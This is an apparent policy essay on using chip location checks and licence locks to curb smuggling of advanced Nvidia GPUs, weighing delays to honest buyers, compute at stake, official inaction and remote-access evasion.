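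A reporting system may still delay deliveries to honest customers. For *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Dylan Martin interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that supplies Nvidia systems in Malaysia. Rudometkin said that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance" under separate export rules that the government issued in November. He would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped his customers get approval. If officials refuse the next shipment because earlier chips are unconfirmed, the always failure returns, caused by an official's decision instead of a fault in a chip.

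How much a location check limits the use of smuggled chips depends on how quickly people act. If each of the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian case delivered 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, together they could perform 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days, about an eighth of the estimated computation used to train GPT-4, and about one and a half times GPT-4's total in a year. A location check can alert people to the smuggling but, unlike a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, it does nothing to slow whoever has the device. American officials also have no practical way to recover chips from a data centre in China.

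Officials can still block the next order. If a shell company ships 2,400 chips every three months and investigators need two years to expose it, 19,200 chips get through. If a failed check leads officials to block the company's orders within a month of the first shipment, only the first 2,400 do. The smuggler can register another company, though, so officials also need to connect the new buyer with the old one. Rehman notes that the bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it, and argues that the record should be compulsory.

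Officials may also fail to act on a warning. After Sandia's 1974 letter about unsafe bombs, the responsible agencies mostly delayed, although the warning came from their own laboratory. A commerce department could let location reports pile up because it has too few investigators, or ignore them to protect a trade deal, and the chips would keep running. A lock that stops a chip unless it gets a new licence removes some of that discretion, because officials have to act to keep the chip running.

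Some evasion would never trigger a report. At the hearing on 3 December, Scott referred to reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A chip used this way would pass every location check because it is where its owner said it would be. The November export rules are aimed at this gap. Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

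Foster's planned bill would go back to automatic denial. As Newsroom America describes it, an advanced chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. That would stop some smuggled chips without waiting for an official to read a report, but an honest owner's chip would again depend on a valid licence arriving in time.
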